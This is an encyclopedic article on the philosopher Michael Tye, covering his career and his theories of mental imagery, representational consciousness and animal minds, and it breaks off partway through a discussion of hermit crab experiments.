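# Michael Tye: career and work on consciousness in humans, animals and machines

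## From physics at Oxford to a theory of mental images, 1950 to 1991

Michael Tye (born 1950) is a British philosopher of mind who has taught at the University of Texas at Austin since 2003. Philosophers know him best for the theory that what an experience represents determines what it feels like, which he developed in the 1990s as PANIC theory. He later argued that many animals are conscious. After a long career as a physicalist, he then adopted a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness, or something close to it, is a basic feature of the smallest parts of matter.

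A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to bite into a lemon, but not to grow a fingernail. The phenomenal character of an experience is what it feels like to whoever has it. The taste of lemon, for example, differs in phenomenal character from the taste of honey.

The hard problem is the question of why physical processes in a brain give rise to any feeling at all, and why to one feeling rather than another. When you touch a hot pan, a physiologist can trace the signal from your fingertip to the spinal cord and brain, and back to the muscles that pull your hand away. It seems that this account could be complete and still not explain why touching the pan hurts, rather than tickling or causing no feeling at all.

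Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Physicalists often cite examples like the heat of bathwater. People once thought heat was a separate fluid, but it turned out to be the motion of molecules. A physicalist expects that the pain from the hot pan will also turn out to be something physical.

Representational content is what a mental state conveys about the world, accurately or inaccurately. For example, a straight straw looks bent in a glass of water, so the visual experience has inaccurate content, much as a belief that the corner shop is open can be false.

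### Education and posts

Tye went to Oxford to study physics. He writes on a personal website that he switched to the joint degree in physics and philosophy because the physics degree required a day a week in the laboratory and the joint degree required none. By the end of the degree he had decided to pursue only philosophy, and he then moved to the United States. Sources disagree about where he earned his doctorate. The University of Texas at Austin's *College of Liberal Arts Faculty* list gives New York University in 1975. Closer to Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, a profile that Tye checked in May 2025, gives the State University of New York. Other biographical notes name either Stony Brook or Buffalo, two campuses of that university.

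The dates of Tye's early posts come from a directory entry, *Tye, Michael*. Tye was an assistant professor at Haverford College in Pennsylvania in 1975–76. He then taught at Northern Illinois University in DeKalb from 1976 to 1987, where he became an associate professor in 1982. In 1984 he was a visiting fellow at Oxford. After a year at the University of California at Santa Barbara, he joined Temple University in Philadelphia in 1988 and became a full professor there in 1991.

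Tye's British posts overlapped with his time at Temple. The directory lists him as a professor at King's College London from 1991, but he describes the post as a visiting professorship that he held for about ten consecutive years. His account is more likely, since the directory also has him starting as a full professor at Temple in 1991. He also held a chair at the University of St Andrews, starting in 1996, and describes his time in that post as brief.

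He moved to Texas in 2003. The only distinction documented in the University of Texas at Austin's own records is a named post, the Dallas TACA Centennial Professorship in the Liberal Arts. He held it by 2012–13, according to that year's faculty list, and still held it in the spring of 2026.

### Sensing redly

The first publication by Tye listed in the bibliography of Philosophie.ch's *Michael Tye* dates from 1975 and concerns a puzzle about after-images. Someone who stares at a bright green patch for half a minute and then looks at a white wall will have a reddish after-image. Something seems to be red, but the wall is white and nothing in the viewer's brain has turned red, so the puzzle is what has the colour.

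One traditional answer is that you are aware of a private mental object, a sense datum, and that the sense datum is red. This answer relies on a principle that Batty, in *Adverbialism*, identifies as the adverbialist's target: if it sensibly appears to someone that there is a thing with a certain quality, then there is a thing that the person is aware of and that has that quality. Anyone who accepts the principle has to say that a red object exists somewhere. This should especially worry a physicalist, because a red item that nobody else can observe, and that no surgeon will find, does not look like part of the physical world.

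The adverbial theory, which Tye defended, rejects the principle. Its supporters think the grammar of "she has a red after-image" is misleading. They compare it to "she danced a waltz". A waltz doesn't exist apart from the dancing, and to dance a waltz is to dance in a certain way. Similarly, they say, to have a red after-image is to sense in a certain way, to "sense redly". This involves only a person and a way of sensing, so there is no inner red object to explain.

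Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher who then believed in sense data, had raised a problem for the adverbial theory that many still regard as fatal. *On the Adverbial Analysis of Visual Experience* (1975), his contribution to a journal symposium on the theory, sets out the problem. Suppose one person has a red, square after-image and a green, round one, while another has a green, square after-image and a red, round one. The adverbial theorist describes both people as sensing redly, squarely, greenly and roundly, even though their experiences plainly differ.

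An obvious repair is to fuse the adverbs, so that the first person senses "red-squarely" and "green-roundly". This separates the two cases but creates another problem. Anyone who has a red, square after-image has a red after-image, and this ought to follow logically. It doesn't follow if "red-squarely" is a single word whose parts have no meaning of their own. Sense-data theorists avoid this problem because they hold that there are two inner objects, each with a colour and a shape.

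Tye's reply, "The Adverbial Theory: A Defence of Sellars Against Jackson", came directly after Jackson's paper in the same issue. It defended the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, whose version of the theory Jackson had attacked. Tye returned to the subject at much greater length in *The Philosophical Review* in 1984. A defender of the theory needs a way to record that the redness goes with the squareness without introducing an object to which both belong. Most philosophers of perception think that no one, including Tye, has managed this, and they treat the adverbial theory as dead. The theory was right that a description of an experience can use the word "red" without anything inside the person being red, and Tye kept that idea when he later gave up the theory.

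### Doing without mental events

The adverbial theory removes mental objects. In two papers with the American philosopher Terence Horgan, Tye went further and argued against mental events. The first, "Against the Token Identity Theory" (1985), appeared in a volume on Donald Davidson, the philosopher most closely associated with that theory. A token identity theorist holds that each particular mental event is identical to a particular physical event. On this view, the twinge in your tooth at noon is a particular burst of activity in your nervous system. Many physicalists found the theory attractive because it does not require every twinge, in every creature, to be the same kind of brain activity.

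Horgan and Tye rejected the view that each mental event is identical with a brain event, but they were not trying to make the mind non-physical. The title of their 1988 follow-up, "Braving the Perils of an Uneventful World", is a pun on a world that contains no events. If there are no events, there are no mental events, so the question of which brain event a twinge is identical with does not arise. There is only a person whose tooth aches and whose nerves are in a certain condition.

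*The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989), Tye's first book, turns this into a general account that covers beliefs and desires as well as sensations. Tye calls it the operator theory because it treats psychological words as operators, expressions that work like adverbs and modify a description of a person. On this account, a statement about someone's mind refers to the person, not to any inner object or event.

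Such a view has difficulty with causation. "The toothache caused the wince" looks like a statement that one event caused another, and Tye has to deny that it is. The natural substitute is "she winced because her tooth ached", which joins two sentences about a person and names no events. It is unclear whether psychologists can put all their causal claims in that form. In a science of the mind, researchers tend to talk freely about inner states and the operations that act on them, and Tye's next book was about such a science.

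### *The Imagery Debate*

In his second book, *The Imagery Debate* (1991), Tye took up a dispute about what people are doing when they form a mental image and inspect it. Many people do this to answer the question "Do frogs have lips?", with which Tim Crane (1993) opens his review of the book in the journal *Mind*. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn held that mental images are in important ways like pictures, while the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn and Geoffrey Hinton held that they are more like descriptions. Tye had been writing about the dispute since 1984.

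Experiments on reaction times gave the picture side its best evidence. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults pairs of line drawings of angular block figures. Subjects had to decide, as fast as they could, whether the two drawings showed the same object at different orientations or an object and its mirror image. When the objects were the same, response time rose in a straight line with the angle between them, from about one second at 0 degrees to between four and six seconds, depending on the person, at 180 degrees. It made no difference whether the rotation was in the plane of the page or in depth. People seemed to be turning a solid object in the imagination at a steady rate.

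Kosslyn's own group found a similar pattern for distance. In one experiment, subjects memorised a map with landmarks, imagined travelling from one landmark to another, and pressed a button on arrival. Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, reported that longer distances took longer to scan, even when the same amount of material lay between start and target. Larger images also took longer to scan than smaller ones. A list of facts about the map would not obviously produce this pattern, since looking up a landmark on a list need not take longer when it is farther from the starting point.

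Pylyshyn answered that people know from experience that it takes longer to shift their gaze across a longer distance, and may time their responses to match when an experimenter asks them to imagine doing it. Borst and Kosslyn (2008), in setting out this objection, concede that the times would then not be evidence of how the mind stores an image. Their own experiments compared how people scan mental images with how they scan things they see. Scanning was slower when the images came from long-term memory, but the rates in imagery and perception correlated highly. This is decent evidence that imagery and perception share mechanisms, but weaker evidence that imagery uses pictures, because vision itself might not use them, a point Pylyshyn has pressed and Tye accepts.

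People who have had little or no mental imagery since birth perform quite typically on mental rotation tasks, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. This later finding makes it harder to treat rotation times as a record of something the subject consciously sees in the mind's eye, though an unconscious process could still be performing the rotation.

Crane uses a map of Britain to explain how something in the brain could be like a picture without literally being one, since nobody in this debate thought there were photographs in the skull. The map has a dot for London and a dot for Manchester, and their relative positions show that Manchester lies to the north. No part of the map stands for the relation of being north of something, whereas the sentence "Manchester is north of London" contains a phrase that does. Kosslyn's "quasi-pictures" resemble the map, and Pylyshyn's "structural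 descriptions" resemble the sentence.

Tye thought each side was partly right. He rejected the view that images are structural descriptions, but he also thought Kosslyn's theory could not account for depth, the way some parts of an imagined object seem nearer than others. For that he turned to David Marr's theory of vision, which includes an intermediate stage called the 2½-D sketch. The sketch represents the distance and slant of the surfaces visible from the viewer's position. It is not a full three-dimensional model because it leaves out the hidden sides of objects.

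Tye proposed that mental images are "interpreted symbol-filled arrays". When you imagine a tabby cat, the array is a set of cells in a medium that vision and imagery share, and relations between cells represent spatial relations between parts of the cat. Tye took this part from Kosslyn. Each cell contains symbols for features of one small patch of surface, such as its colour, intensity and texture. These symbols are more like words than paint, so a cell that represents orange fur is not itself orange. The array also has a sentence attached, to the effect that it represents a cat. Bill Seeley explains in a 2003 review, also called *The Imagery Debate*, that without this sentence Tye counts the array only as a representation of surfaces from a viewpoint, not as an image.

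The mixture helps with a famous objection to picture theories. You can imagine a striped tiger without imagining a definite number of stripes, whereas a picture of a tiger supposedly has to show a definite number. Tye answers that pictures can leave things open too. A black-and-white photograph of a British postbox does not represent the box as red or any other colour, even though the photograph is sharp and nothing blocks the view of the box. He also uses the limits of this indefiniteness to argue against the view that images are descriptions. You cannot imagine two objects together without imagining some spatial relation between them. But you can mention a cup and a spoon in a description without saying how they are arranged, so it is hard to see why images would have this limit if they were descriptions.

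In Pylyshyn's beaker experiment, four-year-olds looked at a tilted beaker, half full of fluid, and then drew it from memory. They typically drew the fluid's surface at right angles to the sides of the beaker, as it would be if the beaker stood upright, although they described it correctly when reporting what they could see. Pylyshyn concluded that the children's images followed their beliefs and that perception does not work that way. On the account that Tye took over from Marr, however, knowledge also helps to organise ordinary vision. Seeley supports this with the example of adults in beginners' drawing classes, who tend to draw a chair in front of them as if from higher up because they know its shape. If belief affects seeing, its influence on imagery is no reason to think that imagery is unlike seeing.

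Seeley's main criticism concerns the attached sentence. Vision needs interpretation because the array builds up from light on the retina, and at first nothing in it marks off one object from another. Stored knowledge about the shapes of things then divides it into objects. In imagery, the array for the imagined cat comes from stored knowledge about cats rather than from the eye. It should therefore contain the relevant divisions from the start, which would make further interpretation redundant.

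This is a good objection to Tye's claim that the sentence divides the array into objects. It is a weaker objection to his claim that the sentence also determines what the image is of. The same array would serve as an image of either of two identical twins, so something besides the array has to determine which twin it is an image of. Tye could drop the first claim and keep the second, though the parallel with vision would then be less neat.

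Reviewers received the book well. Nigel Thomas (1994), in a review also titled *The Imagery Debate*, judged its handling of the arguments generally excellent and recommended it very warmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* places Tye among the sophisticated defenders of the picture theory, while Crane presents him as drawing on both sides and endorsing neither. Crane's reading fits the details better, because Tye's theory puts symbols in the cells and adds a sentence.

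The chapter on how images feel is the most important one for the rest of Tye's career. Many philosophers believed in qualia, meaning felt qualities of an experience that don't represent anything. On their view, an imagined sunset has a certain glow for the person imagining it, beyond anything the image represents about sunsets. Tye denied that mental images have any such qualities. He had already argued the same for visual experience, following the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, and he now held that representational content alone could account for both imagery and perception. Crane thought this was perhaps the most controversial chapter in the book.

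It also marks a break with the papers of the 1970s and 1980s. By 1991 Tye had judged the adverbial theory inadequate as an account of mental images. He reintroduced inner items as arrays in the brain, which had no colours of their own. In 1975 he had treated the red of an experience as a way of sensing, but he now treated it as a colour that the experience represented something as having.

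## The representational theory of consciousness, 1995 to 2015

In *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), Tye extended his account of mental images to everything people feel, including pains, itches, anger and low moods. The resulting view, known as representationalism, implies that if two experiences represent the same qualities, they feel the same. The view is attractive to a physicalist, as Tye then was, because a purely physical thing can represent something, as a thermometer represents the temperature. If feeling is a kind of representing, it is less mysterious that a brain can feel.

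### Looking for the experience

The argument starts from an observation that G. E. Moore made in 1903 and Gilbert Harman revived in 1990. In *The puzzle of transparency*, Tye (2015) turns it into an exercise in which you sit in front of a red apple, with a banana some way to its left. You can move your attention from one to the other, and when you do, you will probably notice something new, such as an irregularity in the shape. But when Tye tries to move his attention from the apple to his visual experience of the apple, he finds that he can't. At most, he notices more about the apple.

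Transparency is the claim that when we attend to an experience, we find only the qualities it represents and no qualities of the experience itself. Tye thinks it also holds for pain. If you attend to a pain in your foot, your attention goes to your foot, not to your head, where the experience presumably is.

Tye claims that people are not aware of their own experiences, which sounds absurd. He defends the claim by distinguishing being aware of a thing from being aware that something is the case. *Transparency, Qualia Realism and Representationalism* gives the example of a cook who is facing away from the oven when a kitchen timer dings. She becomes aware that the muffins are done, but she is aware of the timer and not of the muffins. In the same way, she can be aware that she is having an experience of a tomato while being aware only of the tomato and its qualities. Tye also proposes a test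 for whether you are aware of a thing, which is that you can at least ask "What's that?" about it. You cannot ask this about a perfectly camouflaged moth on a tree trunk, and he thinks you cannot ask it about a visual experience either.

Amy Kind objects that experiences are more like window panes. You normally look straight through a pane, but you can see the glass if you tilt your head. Tye answers that glass is only nearly transparent, while experience is perfectly so, but this only restates the disagreement. Ned Block, an American philosopher and one of the theory's most persistent critics, makes a more serious objection. He thinks we cannot tell by introspection whether the redness we find belongs only to the tomato or whether we are also aware of a quality of the experience, so we have to settle the question by theory.

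Transparency, even if true, does not by itself establish representationalism. When you attend to your experience of a tomato, the only qualities you find are the redness and roundness it presents, and if they change, the feel changes. Tye argues that the simplest explanation is that these qualities determine the feel. Some philosophers say instead that seeing a tomato is a direct relation to the tomato and involves no representation. Tye objects that you could hallucinate a tomato and have an experience that felt exactly the same, with no tomato present. His opponents have to deny that the two experiences share a phenomenal character, which is hard to believe but not easy to refute.

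### The PANIC theory

A road sign represents a bend, but there is nothing it is like to be a road sign, so Tye has to say which representations have phenomenal character. He identifies phenomenal character with Poised, Abstract, Nonconceptual, Intentional Content, or PANIC. Seeing a ripe tomato and feeling a pain in the foot both meet all four conditions. Frankish reprints the passages that set out these conditions in *Consciousness*.

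Intentional content is another name for representational content, so an experience has to represent something. This rules out felt qualities that represent nothing. Tye explains representation as tracking. Macpherson (2003), in a review titled *Consciousness, Color and Content*, gives Tye's definition: a state represents that P if, in optimal conditions, the creature would be in that state if and only if P were the case, and because P was the case. For example, when the light is good and your eyes are working properly, a certain state of your visual system occurs if and only if something red and round is in front of you, and because it is there. That state therefore represents something red and round. Similarly, the state you enter when you step on a nail tracks tissue damage in your foot, so it represents damage there.

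The phrase "in optimal conditions" allows for experiences that are mistaken. Under a red lamp, a white ball may put you in the state that normally tracks red things, so you misrepresent the ball as red. On Tye's account, a man with heart trouble who feels a pain in his left arm is also under an illusion, because his experience represents damage in an arm that is healthy.

Many philosophers doubted that bodily feelings represent anything, and Tye replied by proposing what particular feelings represent. In his account, a throbbing pain represents a rapidly pulsing disturbance. An ache represents a disturbance inside the body without sharp boundaries, which would explain why it is hard to say exactly where an ache is. The feeling of anger represents a set of bodily changes, such as rising blood pressure and clenched teeth. The account is much less convincing for moods than for aches. Tye says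 that moods represent departures from the body's normal balance, but admits that it is hard to say exactly what each one represents.

The representational theory also has to explain why pain is unpleasant. In 1995 Tye attributed this largely to how people react to pain, by disliking the feeling and worrying about the part of the body that hurts. Later, in "Another Look at Representationalism about Pain", he argued that the experience itself represents the damage as bad for the person. Some patients who have had frontal lobe surgery for severe pain say that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. On Tye's view, their experience still represents damage but no longer represents it as bad. He and Brian Cutter defended this account in "Tracking Representationalism and the Painfulness of Pain" (2011). One objection is that badness doesn't seem like something a nervous system could track.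 Cutter and Tye replied that the relevant badness is aptness to harm, which is an ordinary fact about a bodily disturbance.

The content must also be nonconceptual, meaning you can have the experience without concepts for what it represents. Tye's best evidence comes from colour. A 1950 dictionary of colour contained 7,056 samples but only 4,000 names, and by some estimates people can tell about ten million colours apart. You see the tomato's exact shade, but you have no concept that would let you pick it out again tomorrow. A baby can feel a pain in its foot without any concept of tissue damage.

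Beliefs require concepts, so this condition rules them out. Tye accepts that it often feels like something to think. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Qualia*, he attributes the feeling to inner speech, images and emotions that accompany the thought. Terence Horgan, his co-author from the 1980s, came to disagree, holding that some thoughts have a feel of their own.

Macpherson raises a problem about shapes. You can see the same figure as a square or as a regular diamond, and the two experiences feel different. Tye can't give the natural explanation, that you are thinking of a single shape in two ways, because ways of thinking belong to concepts. He needs to find a quality that only one of the experiences represents, and Macpherson doubts that anyone has shown how.

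The content is abstract in the sense that no particular object is part of it. If someone swapped the tomato for an exact duplicate while you blinked, your experience would feel the same. A person who has lost a foot can feel a pain "in the foot" just like the pain of someone who still has the foot. Under this condition, how an experience feels depends only on general qualities such as redness, not on the individual tomato or foot.

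Finally, the content must be poised, meaning that it stands ready to affect beliefs and desires directly. The experience of the tomato can make you believe that something red is there, and the pain can make you want to move your foot, though they may not do so if you are distracted. This condition excludes the early stages of visual processing, which carry information that only later stages of vision use.

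It is also meant to exclude blindsight. People with this condition say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess accurately what is there when an experimenter makes them choose. Tye says their visual states are not poised because they do not believe their guesses. Macpherson replies that a patient who learned about this success rate might start to believe the guesses, presumably without starting to see. Tye could answer that such beliefs come from knowing the success rate and not directly from the visual state. But as Macpherson also points out, the more Tye says about how a state must affect beliefs, the more the theory explains consciousness by what a state does rather than by what it represents.

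### Identical brains, different feelings

What a brain state tracks depends partly on what is outside the head. If evolution had connected the brain state you are in when you look at a tomato to green things instead of red ones, then on Tye's theory that state would feel the way seeing green feels. Two people with identical brains could therefore feel different things. In his review of Tye's 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the British philosopher David Papineau says that this is not incoherent "but it is certainly strange". Many philosophers consider this implication the main reason to reject the theory.

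Tye accepts this consequence, and he and Alex Byrne defended it in "Qualia Ain't in the Head" (2006), whose title echoes Hilary Putnam's slogan about meanings. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there mean something different by "water", even if their brains match ours. Byrne and Tye hold that feelings depend on the environment in a similar way. Their main opponent was Adam Pautz, who also believes that experiences represent but argued that findings about the brain count against making their feel depend on the environment. The comparison with meaning shows that the view is coherent, but doesn't make the view much less surprising. Most people think that what happens inside them determines how a pain feels, whereas few thought they could tell the chemistry of water from how it feels to say the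 word.

The dependence on surroundings also threatens self-knowledge. If the content of your thought depends on whether your rivers contain water, it seems you would have to check the rivers to know what you are thinking. Or, if you can know your thought without checking, you could apparently deduce that water exists without investigating the world. Tye and Brian McLaughlin argued in papers published in 1998 that neither follows. They held that you can know without looking that you are thinking about water, but you can't discover by reflection alone that this thought requires water to exist, so you can't make the deduction.

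The best-known attempt to use this strangeness to refute the theory is Inverted Earth, a thought experiment Block published in 1990. Inverted Earth is like our planet except that everything has the complementary colour, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are swapped too, so they call their yellow sky "blue". While you are asleep, scientists take you there and put lenses in your eyes that reverse the colours again. When you wake up, the sky looks as it always did, and everyone around you agrees that it is "blue".

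Years later, the brain state that used to occur when you looked at blue things regularly occurs when you look at yellow things. If the state represents whatever it currently tracks, it has come to represent yellow. A representationalist would then have to say that the sky now looks yellow to you, although you never noticed a change. Block concludes that the feel can't be the content, because the content changed while the feel stayed the same.

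Tye answers in *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000) that the content of your experience doesn't change. The experience represents the colour it would track in optimal conditions, which is still blue. Optimal conditions for human vision don't include wearing colour-reversing lenses on a planet with inverted colours. So the sky goes on looking blue to you, however long you stay, and you are wrong about its colour.

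Macpherson thinks this is better than the answer Tye gave in 1995, but sees a new problem. Like many philosophers who accept Putnam's argument, Tye thinks that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's language community. After enough years among people who use "blue" for yellow, you will mean yellow by "blue" as well. When you say "the sky looks blue to me", you will be expressing the belief that it looks yellow, which on Tye's account is false. You would then be badly wrong about how things currently look to you. Macpherson develops the objection in a separate paper, where she argues that Inverted Earth is a more serious problem for theories like Tye's than philosophers had realised. Tye's reply also applies only to the traveller. The original oddity remains, because a species that evolved with different connections could still share our brain states and not our feelings.

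The theory also requires colours to exist independently of experience. If being blue just meant causing a certain kind of experience, Tye could not explain that experience by saying that it represents blue. In "Of Colors, Kestrels, Caterpillars, and Leaves" (2001), Tye and Peter Bradley defended the commonsense view that surfaces have their colours whether or not anyone is looking. A standard objection is that orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while some reds don't look like a mixture of anything, and no physical property of surfaces seems to match this difference. Bradley and Tye argued that the view that colours are physical can account for this difference.

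### The unity of experience and the limits of concepts

You may see a tomato, hear music on the radio and feel a pain in your foot, all as parts of one overall experience. Philosophers had asked what joins these experiences together. In *Consciousness and Persons* (2003), Tye argued that there is only one experience, which represents the tomato, the music and the damaged foot together, so there are no separate experiences to join. The phrase "the visual experience" describes this one experience by mentioning only some of what it represents. He likewise argued that an uninterrupted stretch of consciousness is a single long experience.

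Split-brain patients are a hard case for the one-experience view. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of their brains to treat epilepsy, and in some experiments each half responds to information that seems unavailable to the other. Tye concluded that such a patient is still one person, whose consciousness divides in two under the experimental conditions. This lets him keep the view for ordinary people, but it also means that one person can have more than one experience at a time.

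*Consciousness Revisited* (2009) made a bigger change. It concerns Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, she seems to have learned a fact that isn't physical.

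Many physicalists answer that Mary only acquires a new concept. Someone can know that Cicero was an orator and later learn that Tully was, although "Cicero" and "Tully" are names for the same man. In the same way, they say, Mary already knew about the experience under its scientific description, and she gains a concept of it that people can have only by having the experience. Tye had defended a version of this answer as late as 2003.

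By 2009 he thought that there were no such special concepts. People can have a concept they only partly understand, because they rely on others who know more. Someone who thinks you can get arthritis in the thigh is wrong about arthritis, and so must have the concept of it. In the same way, Mary could have ordinary concepts of colour experience without leaving her room. Tye now said that what she gains is acquaintance with a thing. You can know many facts about Venice without knowing Venice, which you get to know by going there, and Mary gets to know red when she sees it. This account doesn't require a non-physical fact, though critics can ask why becoming acquainted with red should feel so much like finding something out. Tye was still a physicalist in this book, and the doubts that led him away from standard physicalism came later.

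### From contents to qualities

Tye's theory of phenomenal character was also changing. In 1995 he had held that seeing a tomato and hallucinating one could have the same content, roughly that there is something red, round and bulgy in front of you. He came to think that when you see a tomato, the content of your experience includes that particular tomato. Your experience is accurate only if that tomato is the way it looks, and another red, round thing in its place would not make it accurate. Around 2006 he therefore concluded that seeing and hallucinating have different contents, because a hallucination has no actual tomato to include. But he still thought that they could feel exactly the same, so an experience's phenomenal character, or how it feels, could not be its content.

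In 2009 Tye concluded that phenomenal character is the complex of qualities that an experience represents. An experience as of a tomato represents the same redness, roundness and bulginess whether or not there is a tomato. He still required the state to be poised and to represent these qualities nonconceptually, but he no longer identified its feel with a content. He held that the arrangement of the represented qualities also helps fix the feel. He used this to explain why a red square to the left of a green triangle looks different from a red triangle to the left of a green square, although the colours and shapes are the same.

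Tye also argues for this view directly. When you look at the sky and try to attend to how its blue looks to you, you attend only to the blue. If the sky's colour and the feel of your experience were two qualities, you should be able to attend to the feel and ignore the colour. You can't, so Tye concludes that they are one quality. Block could reply that two qualities might always come to our attention together, which the exercise doesn't rule out.

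A related change came from his work on thought with Mark Sainsbury. *Seven Puzzles of Thought* (2012) takes up an old puzzle about how someone can believe that Hesperus is visible in the evening and deny that Phosphorus is, even though both names refer to the planet Venus. Sainsbury and Tye say that the two thoughts have the same content, which they treat as a set of possible worlds, but involve different concepts. They distinguish the concepts by their historical origin, not by what any individual thinker associates with them. One concept began when people named a star they saw in the evening, the other when people named a star they saw in the morning.

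Tye also used possible worlds to define the content of experience. The content of your experience of Tom is the set of possible worlds in which Tom is red, round and bulgy. In a hallucination there is no Tom, so the set is empty. Hallucinating a tomato and hallucinating a lemon therefore have the same content, even though they feel different. This gave Tye a further reason to base phenomenal character on qualities rather than on content.

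### A redness that nothing has

The theory therefore relies heavily on qualities that nothing present has. Suppose a white ball looks red to you because of the lighting. Papineau asks how you can be aware of redness when nothing in front of you is red. Tye can't reply that your experience is red, because he denies that experiences have the colours they represent.

Tye answers by comparing the senses to a speedometer. Engineers testing a car can disconnect the speedometer from the wheels and make it read 60 mph while the car is standing still. The speedometer then represents a speed the car does not have, because a speed of 60 mph would produce that reading in normal conditions. Tye first used the comparison against Charles Siewert, who had objected that people can't attend to what is not there. Tye agreed, but said that in these cases a quality is there, although nothing nearby has it. He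 repeated the reply in his 2021 book, and Papineau discussed it in his review.

Papineau thinks the comparison works against Tye. A speedometer can represent a speed of 60 mph when the car isn't going that fast, but nobody thinks that speed is somehow present in the speedometer, and Tye needs redness to be present to the person under the illusion. This criticism seems right. The comparison explains how a state can represent an absent quality, but Tye needed to explain how a person can be aware of one.

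Tye has a better argument. He imagines a woman who has lived in a black-and-white room like Mary's but, unlike Mary, never learned all the facts about colour. When she walks out, she hallucinates something red next to something orange and something green, and can then learn that red is more like orange than like green. Tye argues that she could hardly learn this unless she was aware of the three colours, even though nothing around her has any of them. Papineau thinks that the feel of an experience depends on the person's inner state and not on the qualities it represents, so he can say that she learns it by comparing how her own states feel. But then she would have to attend to those states, and Tye thinks the apple exercise shows that nobody can.

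## Animal minds and a fictional android, 1997 to 2018

### A test for simple minds

In 1997 Tye published "The Problem of Simple Minds", a paper on whether there is anything it is like to be a honeybee. He had already developed PANIC theory, which requires conscious states to be poised to affect beliefs and desires. On this theory, an animal with no beliefs or desires has no experiences. Tye could therefore investigate whether bees are conscious by examining whether they behave as if they have beliefs and desires.

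Tye's standard is low enough that a bee might meet it. In Marshall's interview *thinking fish zombie caterpillars*, Tye describes a perceptual concept as roughly a stored memory, acquired through the senses, that helps an animal tell things apart. An animal has a perceptual belief when it applies such a concept to what it senses and the result combines with its needs and other beliefs to determine what it does. A fish can't believe that a hand is dangling in the water, because it has no concept of a hand, but it may believe something simpler.

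Tye's best example of a thinking bee involves alfalfa. The flowers have anthers that spring forward and hit visiting bees hard, and honeybees that have been hit avoid alfalfa afterwards. But when they are released among many acres of it, they have to feed on it or starve. Some learn to land only on flowers whose anthers have already sprung. Others chew through the side of the flower to reach the nectar without setting off the anther. Tye thinks the best explanation is that the bees form simple beliefs about the flowers and act on them.

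Caterpillars fail the test. When one eye receives more light than the other, that side of the caterpillar's body moves more slowly, so it turns towards the light, which is why caterpillars climb trees. If the strongest light is at the bottom of the tree, the caterpillar goes down, even if it starves there. If one eye is removed, it travels in a circle and never changes its route. Tye compares the caterpillar to an automatic door and concludes that there is nothing it is like to be a caterpillar.

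The test will convince only people who accept that conscious states have to be poised. Block thinks a state can be phenomenally conscious without being available to the rest of the mind, so in his view a caterpillar without beliefs might still feel something. In his later book about animals, Tye used an argument that didn't depend on his own theory.

### Newton's rule

*Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs: Are Animals Conscious?* (2016) is mainly about what counts as evidence for consciousness, not about what consciousness is, as Colin Klein (2017) points out in a review with the same main title. Tye relies on Isaac Newton's rule that similar effects should be attributed to similar causes unless there is evidence that a difference between the cases matters. One of Newton's examples was the falling of stones in Europe and in America.

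To apply the rule to pain, Tye starts with people. Someone who breaks an ankle pulls the foot away, but they also keep their weight off it for weeks and learn to avoid whatever caused the injury. They may also put up with the pain for something they value, as a runner might to finish a race. Tye calls this trade-off behaviour, and he stressed its importance in an interview with Oppenheimer (2026), *How Can We Tell if a Machine is Conscious?* In people, the feeling of pain causes all of these behaviours.

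Tye then looks for the same cluster in an animal. If a fish or a crab shows it, then under the rule, we should suppose that pain is the cause there too. Tye thinks that supposing a different cause would complicate the explanation for no reason.

We then have to check for what philosophers call defeaters, which are facts about the animal that undermine the inference. In *Are insects sentient?* (2016), a short journal commentary, Tye imagines that an autopsy finds no brain in your head, and that other people had been controlling your body from outside. We would conclude that you never felt anything, however convincing your behaviour had been. But not every difference between an animal and us is a defeater. For example, nobody thinks that a crab's ten legs bear on whether it feels pain.

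Tye concludes only that, if we find no defeater, it is rational to prefer the view that the animal feels pain to the view that it doesn't. You could accept this without being confident enough to say that you believe the animal feels pain.

Tye considers two other ways to investigate animal minds. Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron argued that insects have experiences because their brains resemble ours in relevant ways. Tye sympathises with much of this but objects that it relies on a contentious theory of which brain functions produce experience. Other researchers look for signs that animals understand how things appear to them, such as using appearances to deceive other animals. Tye thinks that finding this ability would be good evidence of consciousness but that not finding it would show little, since a one-year-old can feel pain without being able to think of it as pain.

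### Brains unlike ours

Sceptics most often propose the lack of a neocortex, the large outer part of the human brain, as a defeater. Fish don't have one, and some scientists think that nothing can feel pain without it. Tye answers with evidence that children born with almost no cortex still feel many things. Klein finds this evidence reasonably persuasive. But the children can't describe their feelings, so the evidence must come largely from their behaviour. Someone who thinks that feeling requires a cortex can say that the children behave this way without feeling anything.

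Tye also points out that brains vary greatly among animals, and that we don't usually take this as a reason to deny that other animals have experiences. Robert Elwood, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, makes a similar point about vision in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*. Octopuses, crabs and people can all see, although their brains have very different structures. This counts against the claim that only one kind of brain can produce pain, though it doesn't establish that pain works the same way as vision.

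Crabs and bees also have far fewer neurons than people. Tye replies that crabs still show a complex pattern of pain behaviour, so there is no reason to assume that having fewer neurons stops them from feeling pain. A sceptic could answer that a small brain has to use its neurons sparingly, and might produce the behaviour by a simpler process that leaves out the feeling. Tye admits that this is possible, but he doesn't think the possibility alone is enough to overturn the inference from behaviour to pain.

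### Shocked crabs and shaken bees

The crabs in the book's title are hermit crabs, which live in empty sea-snail shells and rarely leave one unless another is available. They prefer the shells of some species to others. Elwood and his colleague Mirjam Appel used this preference to test whether crabs respond to electric shocks purely by reflex. If they do, a shocked crab should be as likely to leave a preferred shell as a less preferred one.

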